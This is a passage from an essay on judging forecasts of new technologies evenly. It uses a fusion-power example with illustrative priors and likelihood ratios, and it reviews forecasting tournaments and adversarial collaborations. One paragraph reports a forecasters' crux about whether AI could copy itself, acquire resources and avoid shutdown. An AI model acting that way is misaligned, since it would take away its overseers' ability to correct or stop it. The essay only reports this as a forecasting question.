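Lifland and colleagues support their date with several other calculations, most of which point to some time between early 2027 and mid-2028. These are less independent than they look, because many extend figures from Anthropic or its staff. The group's own model had also failed an important test. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimate implied. That failure is a reason to expect faster progress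 than the model predicted, but also to put less trust in a revised version that names a particular year.

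## Methods for judging both sides by the same standard

A forecaster can't remove a bias just by resolving to be fair, because she may not know which way she leans. But she can put an arrival claim and the matching non-arrival claim through the same steps:

1. Fix the technology, the test and the date.
2. Ask for the probability in both wordings and reconcile the answers.
3. Take a prior from several reference classes.
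4. List what each side expects to see, and by when.
5. Weigh each sign by its likelihood ratio, whether it has appeared or is missing.
6. Count signs that depend on one another only once.
7. Record the forecast, and score both sides after the deadline.

Fusion power is a good test case because it has a long history of missed dates and much recent news. The events in the example below are real, but the probabilities and likelihood ratios are illustrative guesses.

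### Fixing the claim

"Fusion power by 2035" is too vague to score. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, describes how the American company Helion Energy changed its wording. Helion used to say that its prototype, Polaris, would produce net electricity, meaning more than it consumes. It now says that Polaris will demonstrate electricity from fusion, and any amount would be enough for that. Helion also used to predict that its first power plant, Orion, would begin producing electricity by 2028. It now says on its website that Orion will "begin initial operations" that year, but doesn't say what those are.

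If Orion connects to the grid in 2028 but supplies no power, Helion and its critics can disagree about whether it kept its promise. To avoid such a dispute, this example uses the claim that by the end of 2035, some fusion plant, anywhere in the world, will have sold electricity to a public grid and supplied more than it drew over 30 consecutive days. Meter readings could settle the question. A plant that met these conditions would count even if it lost money, but a laboratory record would not.

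The next step is to ask for the probability in both wordings. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that such a plant will exist and, a week later, a 60% chance that none will. Her answers add up to 90%. Rescaling them to total 100% gives a 33% chance that the plant will exist, but it is better to ask what she had in mind each time. If she was thinking first of three promising companies and then of parts shortages, she should consider both before choosing one number.

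### Fusion's receding dates

People have joked for decades that fusion is always 30 years away. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) tests that claim by fitting curves to estimates of the time left until fusion power, taken from 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. The table shows the paper's figures for the first plant to send fusion power to a grid, with the dates those figures imply.

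| Year | Years away | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

The expected date slipped by almost 30 years between 1992 and 2012, then did not change for a decade. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the joke is wrong and that progress is accelerating.

Their evidence is thin, especially for the early years. Only one of their 23 statements about a first plant dates from before 2000, so the 1992 figure is close to a guess. About a dozen of the 45 publications simply repeat some version of the joke, and one book that set out to dispel the idea that fusion is always 50 years away went into the data as a forecast of 50 years. The straight-line trends were not statistically significant, although the curved ones were. Takeda also has a stake in the subject, since he is chief strategist of a Japanese fusion start-up,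 according to Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?*

In *Fusion power's future*, a letter to Physics Today, a physicist with 60 years in the field describes a different pattern. When the research programmes were 10 years old, the reactor was said to be 10 years away, and when they were 20 years old, it was said to be 20 years away. These forecasts almost exactly match Laplace's rule, which gives an even chance of success within the next m + 1 years after m years without success. Forecasters who keep pushing the date back can therefore be responding sensibly to failure. The physicist adds that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket engines, which hundreds of spacecraft now use.

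To turn this history into a prior, the example treats fusion research as 75 years old at the end of 2026. With a first-year chance of 1/300, Davidson's formula gives a 2.3% chance of success in the nine years to the end of 2035, calculated as 9/(299 + 75 + 9). The invented class of 50 energy technologies gave a 20% chance by 2040, or about 13% by 2035 if the yearly chance is constant. Laplace's rule gives 11%. The example uses a prior of 10% because the figures are too rough to justify anything more exact.

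### Weighing the news of 2026

In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility, a laser laboratory in California, released more energy from fusion than its lasers delivered to the target, though far less than the lasers drew from the grid. It is the only machine that has achieved net fusion energy, according to Shankland (2026) in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the blog of the American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems. If the chance that some machine would have achieved net fusion energy by now is 90% in cases where a fusion plant sells power by 2035 and 30% in cases where none does, the likelihood ratio is 3.

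Commonwealth expects its own demonstration machine, SPARC, to be next. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive as saying in August that SPARC was about 80% complete, but SPARC doesn't count as a demonstration until it works.

Both companies have raised large sums from investors. Commonwealth's $1 billion round was the largest in the industry since its own $1.8 billion round in 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Helion's latest round grew to $500 million in September even though its schedule was in doubt, as Stiffler (2026) reports in *Helion funding round grows to $500M*. But Dina (2026), in *Fusion's best-funded bet raised another $1bn*, attributes fusion's popularity with investors to AI's enormous demand for electricity.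 That demand makes a working reactor more valuable, but it doesn't make the physics easier. If this much investment would occur in 60% of cases where a plant arrives and 40% of cases where none does, its likelihood ratio is 1.5.

Testimony from fusion companies adds less. Commonwealth has applied to connect a power plant to the grid in the 2030s (August, 2026, *Less Than 10 Years?*). *CFS Publishes Papers Validating Physics of ARC Fusion Power Plant* (Proctor, 2026) describes five peer-reviewed papers the company has published on the plant's physics. Outside physicists can check these papers, so they are stronger evidence than the company's word. But they address whether the design can work, not whether it will be selling power by 2035, and Trabish finds experts divided on how soon fusion could be commercial. If fusion companies would sound this confident in 90% of cases where a plant arrives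 and 75% of cases where none does, the likelihood ratio is 1.2.

The doubters can point to delays at Helion. The company first said that Polaris would demonstrate net electricity as soon as 2024, but it has since dropped that goal. In the summer of 2026, an executive admitted that Orion would not reach full power in 2028. Suppose a leading company would slip like this in 45% of the cases where somebody sells fusion power by 2035 and in 75% of the cases where nobody does. The likelihood ratio is then 0.6, which favours the doubters. For the narrower claim that Helion itself will sell power by 2035, the ratio would be much lower, because no other company could make up for the delay.

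| Sign | Chance if a plant arrives | Chance if none does | Likelihood ratio | Probability of arrival so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | | | | 10% |
| Net fusion energy in one machine | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% |
| Heavy investment | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 33% |
| Confident testimony | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 38% |
| Helion's missed milestone | 45% | 75% | 0.6 | 26% |

A 10% prior is odds of 1 to 9, so the whole calculation is

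(1/9) × 3 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.36

and odds of 0.36 are a probability of 0.36/1.36, or 26%. The matching probability that no plant will sell power by 2035 is 74%.

An enthusiast who leaves out the missed milestone ends up at 38%, while a doubter who leaves out the demonstration ends up at 11%, almost where she started. Each can be wrong by 12 points or more without misjudging any piece of evidence.

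The calculation also assumes that the four signs are independent, but the investment and the testimony probably aren't. Executives sound confident partly because they need money, and their confidence helps persuade investors to provide it. Treating the two as one sign with a ratio of 1.5 lowers the probability to 23%.

Doubters can also double-count evidence. Neuhauser describes two academic papers that question Helion's approach. The physicist Timothée Nicolas calculated that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't produce enough fusion energy to overcome its losses. Helion's design also requires the fuel's ions to stay much hotter than its electrons, but the physicist Karl Lackner found that they probably won't in a power plant. Helion answers that its design recovers electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and does so before the ions cool.

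If the two physicists are right, they have explained why Helion dropped its goal. A doubter who multiplies the odds by 0.6 for the missed milestone and by another 0.6 for the papers gets 18%, but much of the second reduction repeats the first. The papers still add some information, because a flaw in the physics is harder to fix than a late delivery. They have little bearing on Commonwealth, which uses a different design.

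### Early checkpoints

Nobody can score the 2035 forecast until 2036 unless a plant opens first. In the meantime, the two sides can agree on signs of progress or delay and write down what each sign would mean for the forecast. The figures in the table are again illustrative.

| Checkpoint | Chance if a plant sells power by 2035 | Chance if none does | Ratio if it happens | Ratio if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
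| Polaris produces net electricity by the end of 2027 | 20% | 5% | 4 | 0.84 |
| SPARC achieves net fusion energy by the end of 2028 | 85% | 50% | 1.7 | 0.3 |
| Builders are at work on a commercial reactor by the end of 2031 | 95% | 35% | 2.7 | 0.08 |

Someone who starts at 26% should move to about 38% if SPARC succeeds on time and to about 10% if it doesn't. Success at Polaris would be more impressive, but failure there would change little because hardly anyone expects success. After each result, forecasters need to revise the figures for later checkpoints. For example, if SPARC fails, work on a commercial reactor by 2031 becomes less likely whichever side is right.

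Writing the ratios down in advance matters as much as choosing the checkpoints. Otherwise, an enthusiast can dismiss a failure at SPARC as a minor early problem, and a doubter can dismiss a success as a laboratory result with no bearing on selling electricity.

A checkpoint also has to be a step toward the technology. Many of the short-range questions in the 2022 forecasting tournament were about topics like hydrogen prices, so accuracy on them was little help in judging forecasts of catastrophe by 2100.

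The tournament also tried to get early results by paying participants for predicting one another's forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains. The people who were best at this gave lower chances of catastrophe, but that is weak evidence that the chances are low, because participants can predict one another's opinions accurately even when they are all making the same mistake.

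### Bets

A bet requires both sides to agree on a definition, a date and a stake. In 2002 Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a machine from a person by conversation. They staked $20,000 for charity and published detailed rules for the test. Kurzweil's less formal predictions left much more room for argument.

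Suppose an enthusiast gives fusion by 2035 a 40% chance and a doubter gives it 10%. The enthusiast bets $25, the doubter bets $75, and the winner takes the $100. Each expects to gain $15 on average.

But the money is tied up for nine years. At 5% interest, the doubter's $75 would earn about $41 in a savings account, while the most she can win from the bet is $25. She should refuse, even though she is confident of winning. The enthusiast's $25 would grow to about $39, and he expects $40 from the bet, so he can still accept. A long bet at these odds therefore deters the doubter more than the enthusiast, and her refusal doesn't show that she secretly agrees with him. Putting both stakes into an account that earns interest for the winner removes the problem.

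It also helps to hold the money until the deadline, even if a plant opens early. Otherwise only the enthusiast can be paid early, which could tempt impatient people to take that side. Hoga and Lehmann similarly found that the chance of early credit can distort forecasts. Bets on checkpoints such as SPARC would be simpler because they tie up the money for only two years.

Even a well-designed bet gives only one result, and it takes many bets, or many scored forecasts, to separate skill from luck.

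### Considering the opposite

Psychologists have tested some of these methods, though not on long-range technology forecasts. In *Considering the Opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) had students who supported or opposed the death penalty read about two studies with conflicting evidence on whether executions deter murder. People in this situation usually find fault with the study they dislike and come away more convinced of what they already believed.

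The psychologists told one group of students to be as objective and unbiased as possible, which made no real difference. They told another group to ask, at each step, whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had produced the opposite result. This group rated the two studies more evenly, and their views did not become more extreme.

An enthusiast can ask herself the same question about Nicolas's paper. Would she have looked so hard for mistakes if an equally careful calculation had shown that Polaris would work? A doubter who dismisses Commonwealth's papers because its own staff wrote them can ask whether he would dismiss a critical paper by a rival company's staff. The experiment showed that asking this question reduces a bias in how people read evidence, but not that it brings their final opinions closer to the truth.

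A geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by the US intelligence community provides better evidence on accuracy. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The training taught people to use reference classes, average several estimates and watch for common biases. Training and teamwork both improved the forecasts over two years, as did putting the top 2% of forecasters in elite teams.

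*Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) followed the training for four years. The training took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by between 6% and 11%. A 10% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.18, which is a useful gain for an hour's work but would not turn a poor forecaster into an excellent one. Most of the questions closed within a year, so the forecasters got regular feedback, whereas someone forecasting the state of fusion in 2035 gets hardly any.

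### When opponents work together

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI in April and May 2023, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The participants were 11 people who were worried that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 and 11 who were sceptical. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worried participants were all experts in the subject, and nine of the sceptics were superforecasters.

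Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. Over the project, the median sceptic's estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%.

Even the fall from 25% to 20% had little to do with the sceptics' arguments. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release.

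Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. Some participants in the 2022 tournament had blamed its format, complaining of anonymous teammates, hasty notes and waits of more than a week for a reply. The later project used calls and smaller groups, but opinions still hardly changed. In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger said he saw no evidence that 1,000 hours of work would have produced agreement.

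The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change their forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The sceptics gave this about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to narrow the gap between their estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, about 5%.

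People who disagree strongly should rarely find a single question that would settle the matter. If both sides expected some event by 2030 to bring them together, their views would already be closer. A series of checkpoints could narrow the disagreement more than the best single one, though the project didn't estimate how much more.

The collaboration did more to identify where the two groups disagreed than to reduce the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450.

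The two groups had also started from different reference classes. The sceptics thought of a world that usually changes slowly, while the worried group thought of what happened to large mammals when humans arrived. The worried group also trusted long chains of theoretical argument more than the sceptics, who wanted demonstrations. A public debate in which each side accused the other of failing to meet the burden of proof would probably not have revealed any of this.

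With only 22 people, the project can't show how such collaborations usually turn out. It recruited its worried experts through staff at its funder, Open Philanthropy, and through the wider effective altruism movement, so they may not be typical of people who worry about AI. Scholars in other fields report somewhat more change in beliefs. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of people who had taken part in adversarial collaborations said that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said that neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Scientific opponents can often design an experiment that gives an answer within months, which isn't possible for people who disagree about the year 2100.

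### Where the procedure can go wrong

The likelihood ratios in the fusion example are guesses, and small changes in them compound. Suppose two forecasters start from the same 10% prior. A cautious one who uses 2 for the demonstration, 1 each for investment and testimony, and 0.4 for the missed milestone ends up at 8%. A hopeful one who uses 4, 2, 1.5 and 0.8, in the same order, ends up at 52%. With the original ratios, raising the prior from 2.3% to 13% raises the final estimate from 7% to 33%.

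A forecaster should therefore report a range, and shouldn't defend 26% against someone who says 20%. The calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree. If one says 8% and the other 52%, they can compare their ratios line by line and may find that they disagree mainly about how to interpret the missed milestone.

A forecaster can also use the procedure to justify a conclusion she has already reached. If she wants 40%, she can adjust her ratios until she gets it. One safeguard is for two people to choose ratios separately before either multiplies them. Another is to have someone who doesn't know the forecaster's opinion draw up the list of signs.

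Correcting for a bias is risky when the bias may not exist. Suppose a forecaster reads that people overestimate the chance that a technology will arrive, so she lowers all her estimates by 5 percentage points. If they were 5 points too high, they are now well calibrated. If they were already well calibrated, they are now 5 points too low, and her average Brier score worsens by as much as it would have improved in the first case. The same deduction would have made the AI forecasts in the 2022 tournament worse, since they were already too low.

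A forecaster's own record is a better guide, but it has to be long enough. Suppose she gave 20 technologies a 30% chance each, so she expected six to arrive, and only four have. She may be too hopeful, but if her forecasts were perfectly calibrated and the 20 cases were independent, she would see four or fewer arrivals about 24% of the time. With a record that short, she has no good reason yet to shift her estimates in either direction.
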